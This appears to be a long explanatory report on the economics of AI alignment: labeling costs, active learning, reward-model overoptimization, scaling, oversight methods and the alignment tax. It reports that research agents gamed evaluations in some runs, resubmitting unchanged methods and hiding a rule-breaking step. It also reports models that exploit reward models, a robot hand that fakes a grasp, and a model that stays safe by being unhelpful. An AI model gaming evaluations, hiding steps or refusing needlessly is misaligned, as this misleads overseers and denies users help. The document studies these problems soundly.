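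The \$4 also leaves out the human work that made the agents' results usable. People had to choose and validate several benchmarks, because methods developed against a single one didn't generalize. They also had to set up monitoring for cheating, which turned up in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others hid a step that broke the rules.

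Automated research might also reduce the amount of training data needed. In an early test, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and its alignment scores came close to those of the released model. Published recipes for open models use a hundred to a thousand times as much data for alignment, but they have to cover far more than the ten problems in this test. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole. They chose these problems partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. For a problem without a benchmark, people would first have to find a reliable way to measure success, which the \$4 an hour doesn't cover.

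## How much does each additional label improve the model?

AI feedback makes labels cheap enough to buy in very large numbers, but a larger dataset often improves a model only slightly. Researchers measure label efficiency, the improvement a method gets from its labels, by comparing either the scores that methods reach with the same number of labels or the number of labels they need to reach the same score.

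The method that is more accurate with a fixed number of labels may need more labels to reach a target accuracy. Suppose that method A reaches 66% accuracy with 5,000 labels and gains 1 point each time the number of labels doubles, while method B reaches 64% with 5,000 labels and gains 2 points per doubling. To reach 70%, A needs 80,000 labels and B needs only 40,000. A team limited to 5,000 labels should therefore choose A, while a team that needs 70% accuracy should choose B.

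The choice of measure also affects how large a difference looks. If accuracy rises by $g$ points per doubling of the labels, a lead of $\Delta$ points is equivalent to having $2^{\Delta/g}$ times as many labels. At 1 point per doubling, a paper could describe the same result as "3 points better" or as "the same accuracy with one eighth of the labels". *AERO* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which answers to have labelled, uses the first kind of measure. It compares methods at equal label budgets by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's answer.

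### Returns to a larger dataset

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the best-known estimate of how much more preference data improves a reward model. Seven reward models of different sizes were trained on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised the models' accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points.

A constant gain per doubling means that the cost of each point also doubles. At \$1 per label, the low end of Lambert's range for human preferences, the costs are:

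| Comparisons | Cost of the added labels | Cost per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 to 16,000 | \$8,000 | \$7,300 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | \$16,000 | \$14,500 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | \$32,000 | \$29,100 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 (extrapolated) | \$64,000 | \$58,200 |

Going from 8,000 to 64,000 labels costs \$56,000 and adds 3.3 points, or about \$17,000 per point. The next doubling would cost about \$58,000 per point, but this is an extrapolation, because none of the seven models was trained on more than 64,000 labels. The actual cost could easily be higher, because the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single human, and a reward model can't predict labels much better than people agree on them.

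In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) contrast the 1.1-point estimate with Llama 2, whose reward model was still improving at 2.9 million examples. To see how much the benefit of additional labels depends on the data, they trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples.

Additional labels helped most on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where each doubling raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset by an average of 2.4 to 4.7%, depending on the model. If those are percentage points, going from 8,000 to 16,000 labels would cost \$1,700 to \$3,300 per point instead of \$7,300. On all four datasets, the larger models gained less from each doubling.

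Shen and colleagues also tested the reward models on other kinds of comparison, using RewardBench, a public benchmark that covers chat, reasoning and safety. For most datasets and most of the benchmark's categories, adding examples didn't improve the score, and it sometimes lowered it. The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. For example, models trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF did better than those trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

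Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a preference dataset report how much better a model does when trained on the full set than on 10–25% of it. In their experiments, 10–25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy, while SafeRLHF required at least half of the data. This threshold is easier to reach than it sounds, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If the final accuracy is 70%, then 95% of it is 66.5%, and gaining the remaining 3.5 points would take about three doublings of the data at the 2020 rate.

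How much new pairs improve the model also affects whether several people should judge each pair. With 30,000 judgments, a team could label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. In the earlier example, one annotator was wrong 25% of the time and a majority of three was wrong 15.6% of the time. By a standard approximation from learning theory, a label with a random error rate of $e$ is worth about $(1-2e)^2$ of a perfect label. The single labels are worth about 7,500 perfect ones and the majority labels about 4,700, so the team should label 30,000 pairs once.

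Experiments with wrong labels support this. Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers at random and saw little change in performance until they had swapped 30–40% of the pairs. However, both the approximation and the experiment cover only random mistakes, not a bias that annotators share. Neither applies to test sets, where wrong labels distort the measurement itself.

### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

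A team also has to decide how to split its budget between demonstrations for SFT and preference comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied this in over 1,000 training runs. They covered summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. At each budget, demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the examples, and comparisons for DPO made up the rest. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

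SFT alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples. With more data, combining demonstrations and comparisons worked best, often with comparisons as the majority. On three of the four tasks (instruction following was the exception), 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75%, so a better split helped about as much as quadrupling the dataset. In mathematics, though, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

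Training without demonstrations usually gave worse results. In mathematics, when demonstrations made up less than 10% of the examples, results were 15–20% better than when DPO was run directly on the base model. The researchers read 50 answers from each model and found that the base model often gave only a final number. DPO penalizes large departures from the model it starts with, so it probably discouraged the long step-by-step solutions that the task required. A small amount of SFT before DPO taught the model that format. Weakening DPO's penalty also helped, but only slightly.

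These results are based on equal costs for demonstrations and comparisons, but the costs are rarely equal. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o for their mathematics data and paid \$0.0023 per demonstration and \$0.0011 per comparison, a ratio of about 2:1. For human labels, they estimate a ratio between 2:1 and 1:1, but the prices they cite, \$0.50 to \$1.00 for a demonstration and \$0.67 for a comparison, give a ratio between about 1.5:1 and 0.75:1. The \$0.67 is an estimate that Lee and colleagues made from list prices, not a price they paid.

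They then replotted the results for mathematics and instruction following at cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. At most of these ratios, it was worth spending more on comparisons after some initial SFT. Extra demonstrations were worthwhile only when the budget was small or a demonstration cost much less than a comparison.

The result for 5,000 and 20,000 examples shows why the conclusion is fairly robust. The smaller dataset has 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons, and the larger one has 15,000 and 5,000. The smaller dataset has fewer of both, so it is cheaper at any prices:

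| Price of a demonstration | Price of a comparison | 5,000 examples, 25% demonstrations | 20,000 examples, 75% demonstrations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$10 | \$1 | \$16,250 | \$155,000 | 9.5 |
| \$2 | \$1 | \$6,250 | \$35,000 | 5.6 |
| \$1 | \$1 | \$5,000 | \$20,000 | 4.0 |
| \$1 | \$5 | \$20,000 | \$40,000 | 2.0 |

The study tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all its preference training used fixed datasets, without a reward model or fresh answers from the model in training. GPT-4o wrote or scored the mathematics data and judged the summaries and the helpful answers, so any bias it has could affect the results. The budgets assume that prompts cost nothing. In mathematics, the answers being compared came from a model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so the runs listed as having few or no demonstrations depended on some that weren't in their budget.

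Raghavendra and colleagues ignore the cost of compute because it was small compared with the cost of labels, but their appendix understates it. They put the market price of renting their GPU at \$1.75 an hour, and training on 10,000 examples took about an hour. Training therefore cost about \$0.000175 per example, not the \$0.00001 printed in the paper. Human labels at \$0.50 to \$1.00 still cost thousands of times more. But their AI labels cost only 6 to 13 times as much as the training, so a team that trained a larger model or tried a dozen settings could easily spend more on compute than on AI labels.

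### Choosing which pairs to label

Labeling a pair of answers barely improves a reward model that already predicts, correctly and with near certainty, which one people will prefer. Active learning aims to select the pairs whose labels would change the model most.

A prediction near 50% isn't enough to identify a pair of answers worth labeling, because the two answers may be equally good. One solution is to train many small predictors on the same labels. If they all give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, another label probably won't help. If half give the first answer a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, a label will show which half is closer to the truth.

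In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used this idea to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted preferences between pairs of answers. The method then selected the pair on which the predictions varied most for labeling. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

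Part of this tenfold saving comes from differences other than selection. The ordinary method collected all its labels on answers from the starting model, while the new method updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels. The new method also changed the training rule, which prevented a late collapse in quality. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the savings with human labels could be quite different.

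Asghari and colleagues also project that 1 million labels could improve a model as much as 1 billion would with ordinary RLHF. They fitted a two-parameter curve to each method's win rate and extended it. For ordinary RLHF, 1 billion labels is 5,000 times the 200,000 they tested, so I would not plan a budget around this projection.

Selection takes more compute per label, mostly to generate answers that nobody labels. The new method generates 32 answers per label, 16 to choose a pair from and another 16 to train the language model, while the ordinary method generates about 4. But the ordinary method needs ten times as many labels, so it generates about 800,000 answers in total, compared with 640,000 for the new method. The saving in labels may therefore have required little or no extra generation. Scoring all the candidates also takes some compute, although the 100 networks add less than 5%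 to the number of parameters.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report a smaller saving. They had 30 open models answer each prompt and used a similar set of small networks to estimate each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. They introduced two rules for selecting pairs of answers that probably differ a lot in quality, because earlier work had found such pairs good for training. The resulting datasets matched or beat those built with fixed rules while using as little as a sixth of the labelled data. A language model provided the labels here as well.

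The new method generates 30 answers per prompt to label two of them, which takes a lot of compute. The fixed rule behind UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, needs only four answers per prompt. If a sixth of the data means a sixth of the prompts, the new method generates 25% more answers in total than UltraFeedback's rule would. With the same number of prompts, it would generate 7.5 times as many.

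One of the fixed rules in the comparison needs no labels. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes the larger model's answer is better. Melikidze and colleagues found that this worked well only for DPO. It also requires a family of models that is good at the task, which a team in a specialized field may not have.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an active method of choosing what to label with random choice, using the same number of labels for each and online DPO on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The active method picks the prompts on which the model's answers are most uncertain, then the pairs of answers between which the model's implied preference is strongest. It had the higher average win rate in only 10 of 27 combinations of task, model and judge. In one of the worst cases,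 the model trained with the active method won 66% of comparisons with the starting model, while the model trained with random choice won 85%.

Oh and colleagues argue that a random sample can teach a modern model most of what it can learn because the model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough. Shen and colleagues had similarly found that choosing pairs of dissimilar answers helped their 350-million-parameter reward model but made little difference to reward models with a billion parameters or more. Neither result rules out the savings that Asghari and colleagues report, because the selection rules were different. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, which doesn't measure disagreement between predictors.

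They also found that the win rate can be misleading. In one run, the share of empty answers rose until every answer was empty, yet the reward model used as the judge still scored the model above the starting model more than 70% of the time. Any estimate of labels saved would have been meaningless for that run. Active selection prevented some collapses of this kind, but in other settings, runs that used it collapsed in the same way.

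The active method took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. Whether this twentyfold overhead is worthwhile depends on the price of labels, although Oh and colleagues consider it hard to justify. If selection reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of $k$, it saves money as long as its extra cost per label is below $(k-1)p$, where $p$ is the price of a label. At \$3 per GPU-hour, the additional 172 seconds cost about 14 cents. Even if each cycle produced only one label, selection would cover that cost at \$1 per label if random choice needed 15% more labels. At one cent per label, random choice would have to need about 15 times as many. However, their method saved no labels, which is a stronger objection to it than the overhead.

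Some selection methods don't save labels even when they work. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, rank pairs by

$$|r_1 - r_2| - |\hat{r}_1 - \hat{r}_2|$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are a reward model's scores for the two answers and $\hat{r}_1$ and $\hat{r}_2$ are the scores implied by the model in training. A high value means that the reward model sees a clear difference that the other model hasn't learned yet. Training on the top 40% of pairs gave better results than training on a random 40%. But the reward model had already scored and labelled every pair, so the method reduces the number of training examples and leaves the labelling bill unchanged.

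Methods that do save labels have to fit the schedule on which people deliver them. With 20,000 labels and an update after every 64, Asghari and colleagues' method would update its models about 310 times, and each update has to wait for the latest labels. A simulated annotator supplies them immediately, but a typical vendor contract delivers them in six weekly batches, which would allow only six updates. A team could ask for smaller and faster batches, but it would need annotators on call throughout the training run and would probably pay more per label.

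## What happens to cost as models grow and tasks get harder to judge?

Most of the experiments on labels used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and answers a person can judge in minutes. Beyond that range, alignment could get more expensive because larger models need more work, because additional compute improves them less, or because people take longer to judge each answer. A method that handles one of these problems well can still handle another badly.

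### Does a larger model take more work to align?

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike claims that most of the development cost doesn't depend on model size. This is plausible for people and software, but not for compute. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model is about 4.6 times as large as the 7-billion-parameter one, and its final post-training runs took 3.8 times as many GPU-hours for the Instruct variant and 9.2 times as many for the Think variant. These ratios depend on how long the developers chose to train, so they don't show how much compute a larger model needs to reach the same level of safety.

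Canale estimates this for one kind of safety, using public data on adversarial training, in which a model trains on inputs designed to fool it. The models were text classifiers based on Pythia, a family of open models. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of robustness grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the size of the model, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger would therefore need about 4 times as much compute to reach the same robustness, with a range of 2.6 to 6 times.

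Pretraining compute grows faster than the defence's compute. Pretraining a model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute if it reads the same text, and a hundred times as much if the amount of text grows in proportion to the model. The defence's compute, as a share of pretraining compute, would fall to 40% of its former level in the first case and to 4% in the second. Each training step on a model ten times larger takes about ten times as much compute, so the larger classifiers presumably needed fewer steps.

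Leike's claim could be right about InstructGPT, but even this slow growth would eventually undermine it for much larger models. Suppose that aligning a small model costs 100 units, 80 for people and software and 20 for compute, and that only the compute cost grows, at Canale's rate. The total would be 160 units for a model ten times larger and about 400 for one a hundred times larger, and the share that doesn't depend on size would fall from 80% to 20%.

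A single exponent is unlikely to hold for every risk. Canale defines a separate burden for each, and in the earlier findings he cites, the effect of model size differs by risk. Larger models were more prone to flattery and more vulnerable to attacks through poisoned training data. But models trained with RLHF became harder to prompt into harmful answers as they grew, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) was unrelated to size within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The robustness of small classifiers is weak evidence about any of these risks.

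### What does more compute buy in RLHF?

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models to see which parts of RLHF produce better results with more compute. They mostly started from the same SFT model, based on the open GLM4-9B, and varied the size of the reward model and the number of answers per prompt. They trained the reward models on human preferences and on labels marking answers to math and coding problems as right or wrong.

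The table gives average scores on five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. The last column gives GRPO's estimated compute per prompt, based on the earlier FLOP counts, relative to the setting that uses the least compute.

| Reward model | Answers per prompt | PPO score | GRPO score | GRPO compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (SFT model) | – | 50.7 | 50.7 | – |
| 9 billion parameters | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 | 1.0 |
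| 32 billion parameters | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 1.4 |
| 9 billion parameters | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 | 4.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 5.7 |

With GRPO, the larger reward model added 1.6 points for about 40% more compute, while quadrupling the number of answers added 1.1 points for four times as much compute. A larger reward model adds little compute during use because it processes each answer only once, although it takes extra compute to train and more memory to run. With the larger reward model, using 16 answers instead of 4 added 0.3 points with GRPO and 0.1 with PPO. The scores have no error margins, so differences that small could be due to chance.

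The results were worse on AlignBench, a test of Chinese-language chat and the study's closest measure of alignment. Hou and colleagues left out its mathematics and reasoning questions to focus on general preferences. The smaller reward model did clearly better, and scores dropped significantly with 16 answers per prompt. The researchers suspect that the larger reward model learned the noise in the preference data. A team that chose its settings by the reasoning tests would therefore have used more compute to train a worse chat model.

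Training for longer didn't help much either. With more than 200,000 prompts, scores on most reasoning tests improved quickly at first and then levelled off, even though the reward kept rising.

Hou and colleagues also varied the size of the model being trained. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter model to 1.9% for one with 200 billion, even though the largest model took far more compute per answer. The largest model may have gained less because larger models start with higher scores and have less to learn, or because its reward model was less than a sixth of its size. The result shows that this training helped larger models less, but not that they are harder to align.

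### Why can more optimization make a model worse?

A reward model only approximates human judgment, so a model trained to score too highly on it can become worse by human standards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

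The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against the smaller reward models, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling. In best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This doesn't change the language model's parameters, but each final answer takes $n$ times as much generation.

They measured how far optimization had moved the model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

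$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the original model, $\pi(y)$ is its probability after optimization, and the average is over answers from the optimized model. The divergence is zero if optimization changes nothing. Suppose instead that the optimized model gives only answers that together had a 10% probability before, in the same proportions as before. Each is now ten times as likely, so the divergence is $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

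With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score rose and fell along these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The original model's score is set to zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimization erodes it. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The second curve probably doesn't hold near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

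Setting the slope to zero gives the stopping point. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$.

The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so each additional unit takes about 2.7 times as many answers. With made-up coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the returns look like this:

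| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Going from 16 answers to 1,400 takes 88 times as much generation and raises the score by about a quarter. A further 43-fold increase lowers the score. In this example, hardly anyone would find the peak score worth the extra generation.

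The gains shrink and then reverse for two reasons. First, the reward model's score is partly noise, so picking the highest-scoring answer favors answers whose scores are too high by chance. If the noise is independent of quality and both are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent improvement is real. Under these assumptions, noise would shrink the gains but never reverse them.

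Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the model starting to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, which is also why old preference data becomes less useful. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

One prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, the reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado. The reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Single prompts don't follow the curve closely, and with 30,000 samples the gold score for this one recovered to 0.55 with an answer about a pothole.

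The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers. It then predicted the gold scores well for up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it. They also found that $\beta$ falls smoothly as the reward model grows, so a larger reward model allows more optimization before the score drops.

A larger language model doesn't seem to need a different stopping point. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, a pattern Hou and colleagues also found later, but both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar effect, so KL can't be used to compare effort across methods.

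The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much collecting fresh labels during training improves the gold score. If a team splits a run into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the predicted score rises by $\beta d \log k$. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount to the score, but it also doubles the labelling cost if every round uses the same number of labels. The prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances from each round add up, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

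Overoptimization also occurs in methods that drop the reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### How can a team predict the returns to compute?

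Reinforcement learning runs are expensive enough that a team would like to know early what the second half of the budget will buy. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to develop a way of predicting this. They describe performance with a curve that levels off:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

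$R(C)$ is the share of problems solved after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the share at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises.

In their longest run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours, and the fitted $B$ was 1.70. With that value, doubling the compute from $C_{\text{mid}}$ raises the model from 50% to 76% of its total gain. The next two doublings bring it to 91% and 97%. The third doubling adds four times as much compute as the first but yields less than a quarter of the improvement.

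To fit the curve, the team set aside 1,000 problems and had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress didn't yet follow the curve. They then tried many combinations of $A$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$, found the best $B$ for each and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

The researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the long run, then continued training to 100,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the later measurements followed it closely. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500 changed the power law's ceiling to 0.74, but the ceiling of their curve stayed at 0.645. In three repetitions of a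 smaller run, the ceiling varied by no more than 0.015, so the researchers treat differences under 0.02 as noise.

Separating the performance ceiling from the speed of progress helps a team decide where to spend money. In one experiment on an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fitted ceiling was right, more training alone could not have done this. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This result differs sharply from the shrinking gains in Hou and colleagues, partly because it compares final performance instead of improvement. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model.

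In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used the first 200 training steps to fit the levelling-off curve and a simpler one in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over that range. They then trained to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off.

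A close fit therefore doesn't show whether a ceiling is near, and two curves that fit equally well could lead a team to opposite decisions about doubling its budget. Predictions were also much less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues had tested their fits mainly on problems like those used in training, where prediction should be easiest.

Both studies measure reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check. The levelling-off curve can't go down, so it can't represent the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues found. During RLHF, a team could fit the curve very closely to the reward model's score and forecast that score reliably while the quality of the answers was falling.

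### Do alignment measures follow similar curves?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fitted a curve to a measure of preference and connected the optimization budget to the number of labels. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. Whichever is smaller, $\log M$ or $K$, limits the gain. More optimization is wasted, or harmful, without more comparisons, and more comparisons are wasted without more optimization.

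For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is close to $\log n - 1$ when $n$ is large, so it grows by the same amount as $\log M$ if $n$ rises in proportion to the number of comparisons, $M$. A team that doubles its comparisons can therefore justify sampling about twice as many answers per prompt. This rule doesn't give the starting value of $n$, which depends on how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others.

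To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each, they found the peak gold score from best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell which fits better. For the larger ones, the square root fitted better, which means each doubling of the data helps slightly less than the one before.

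This is a fit to another model's scores, not to human preferences. The researchers selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and did not train a language model with reinforcement learning. A real training run could well reach its limit sooner.

Canale's $N^{0.60}$ is also a fit on an alignment measure, but it shows how much compute a fixed level of safety needs, not how much safety improves with more compute. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) comes closer to showing that improvement, though it reports measurements without a fitted curve. When the researchers trained a model for safety and helpfulness together in the ordinary way, its average score stayed around 76.5% and its helpfulness score at 53–54%, however many answers they sampled. If the average is the mean of the two scores, safety was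 already above 98%, so sampling more answers could have improved only helpfulness.

The model tended to stay safe by being unhelpful. On prompts that tested safety, more than 30% of its answers received the lowest helpfulness score. Sampling more answers like these adds little useful training signal. The proposed fix is to change the preference data, which looks like a better use of money for this problem than buying more compute.

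### What if people can't easily judge the answers?

All of these experiments assume that correct judgments are available. Gao and colleagues point out that real labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, a problem their gold model doesn't capture. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More labels of that kind would only have made the false grasp more convincing.

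Harder tasks raise the cost of a judgment in two ways, since people take longer and make more mistakes. By the approximation used earlier, a label with a random error rate of $e$ is worth $(1-2e)^2$ of a perfect one. The cost of the equivalent of one perfect label is then

$$\frac{m \cdot w/60 + c}{(1-2e)^2}$$

for $m$ minutes at an hourly price of $w$, plus $c$ for any computing.

Suppose an annotator paid \$30 an hour takes 5 minutes to judge a simple answer and is wrong 15% of the time. The equivalent of a perfect label then costs \$5.10. If a specialist paid \$100 an hour takes an hour to judge a long technical report and is wrong 35% of the time, the equivalent of a perfect label costs \$1,111. Each judgment costs 40 times as much, and the higher error rate multiplies that increase by more than five. A budget based only on the specialist's time per judgment would omit the increase due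 to errors.

For hard tasks like this, Leike expected developers to turn to AI-assisted evaluation. In the simplest version, an AI critic reads the answer and points out possible mistakes, and a person checks them. This saves time if checking a suspected error is easier than finding it. But checking many false alarms can use up the time saved, and if the critic misses a serious error, the person may be falsely reassured.

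If a critic costing \$0.50 per report halves the specialist's time and cuts the error rate from 35% to 25%, the cost of the equivalent of a perfect label falls from \$1,111 to \$202. But if the critic's confident tone misleads the specialist and the error rate rises to 40%, the cost rises to about \$1,260, even though each judgment still takes half as long. Both critics would look equally successful in a study that reported only the time saved. The formula also underestimates the cost if the critic misleads every judge in the same direction.

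In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. If a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, the judge may be able to pick the right answer without being able to work it out. Debate fails if the more persuasive side wins regardless of the truth. Reading a 2,000-word debate takes about eight minutes, or \$13 of the specialist's time, probably far more than the computing costs. Longer debates give the judge more information but cost more to read.

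A developer can also accept supervision from someone less capable than the model. A weaker model, or a person without the relevant expertise, labels the examples, and the stronger model learns from them. It may do better than its supervisor if it picks up the intended task and doesn't copy the mistakes. Researchers express the result as the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{weak labels}} - P_{\text{supervisor}}}{P_{\text{correct labels}} - P_{\text{supervisor}}}$$

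$P_{\text{supervisor}}$ is the weak supervisor's own accuracy. The other two terms are the strong model's accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels and after training on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 78% with weak labels and 90% with correct ones, the method has recovered 18 of a possible 30 points, or 60%. The value is zero if the strong model only matches its supervisor and negative if it does worse.

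A much smaller improvement can give the same percentage. With a supervisor at 85%, a strong model at 88% and a ceiling of 90%, the gap recovered is again 60%, but the gain is only 3 points. If the 88% could be off by one point either way, the true gap recovered could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

PGR also leaves out the price of labels. If weak labels cost \$1 each and correct ones cost \$50, the strong model in the first example reaches 78% with 10,000 weak labels for \$10,000, or 90% with 10,000 correct labels for \$500,000. The weak labels are the better buy if 78% is good enough, but if the task requires 85%, the saving is irrelevant unless more weak labels or a better method could make up the difference.

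Measuring PGR requires correct labels for the ceiling and the test, so researchers have to use tasks with known answers and hide those answers from the supervisor. For work that nobody can judge reliably, a developer can't measure PGR and has to assume that the method works as well as it did on the test tasks. Testing that assumption would require the expert judgments that the method was supposed to avoid.

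## What does alignment cost once the model is in use?

Most training and labelling costs stop when the developer releases the model. But for as long as people use it, the model may do some tasks worse than it would have without alignment, and the safeguards around it use compute on every query.

### Converting lost ability into compute

Researchers usually measure lost ability, or the alignment tax, as the drop in benchmark scores. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which presents a safety-training method for reasoning models, counts any rise as a tax of zero. This convention can produce a positive average tax even when alignment has no effect. If noise raises one run's score by 2 points and lowers another's by 2, the average tax is 1 point. Leike avoids this by counting gains as negative taxes.

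It is also hard to say what a lost point is worth. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike asks how much more compute the aligned model needs at the time of answering to regain the old score. If it always has to write two answers and submit the better one, the tax is 100%. If a share $s$ of tasks needs $n$ answers each, the tax is

$$s(n-1)$$

Sampling four answers on 10% of tasks therefore adds a tax of $0.1 \times 3$, or 30%. Leike gives 40% because he counts all four answers as extra, although the model would have generated one of them anyway.

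These percentages leave out the compute needed to choose between the answers. By the earlier FLOP counts, a judge as large as the model would raise the tax for two answers from 100% to 300%, and a judge a tenth of that size would raise it from 100% to 120%. The 30% figure also holds only if the developer knows which tasks need four answers. If the developer has to sample four answers on every task, the tax is 300%.

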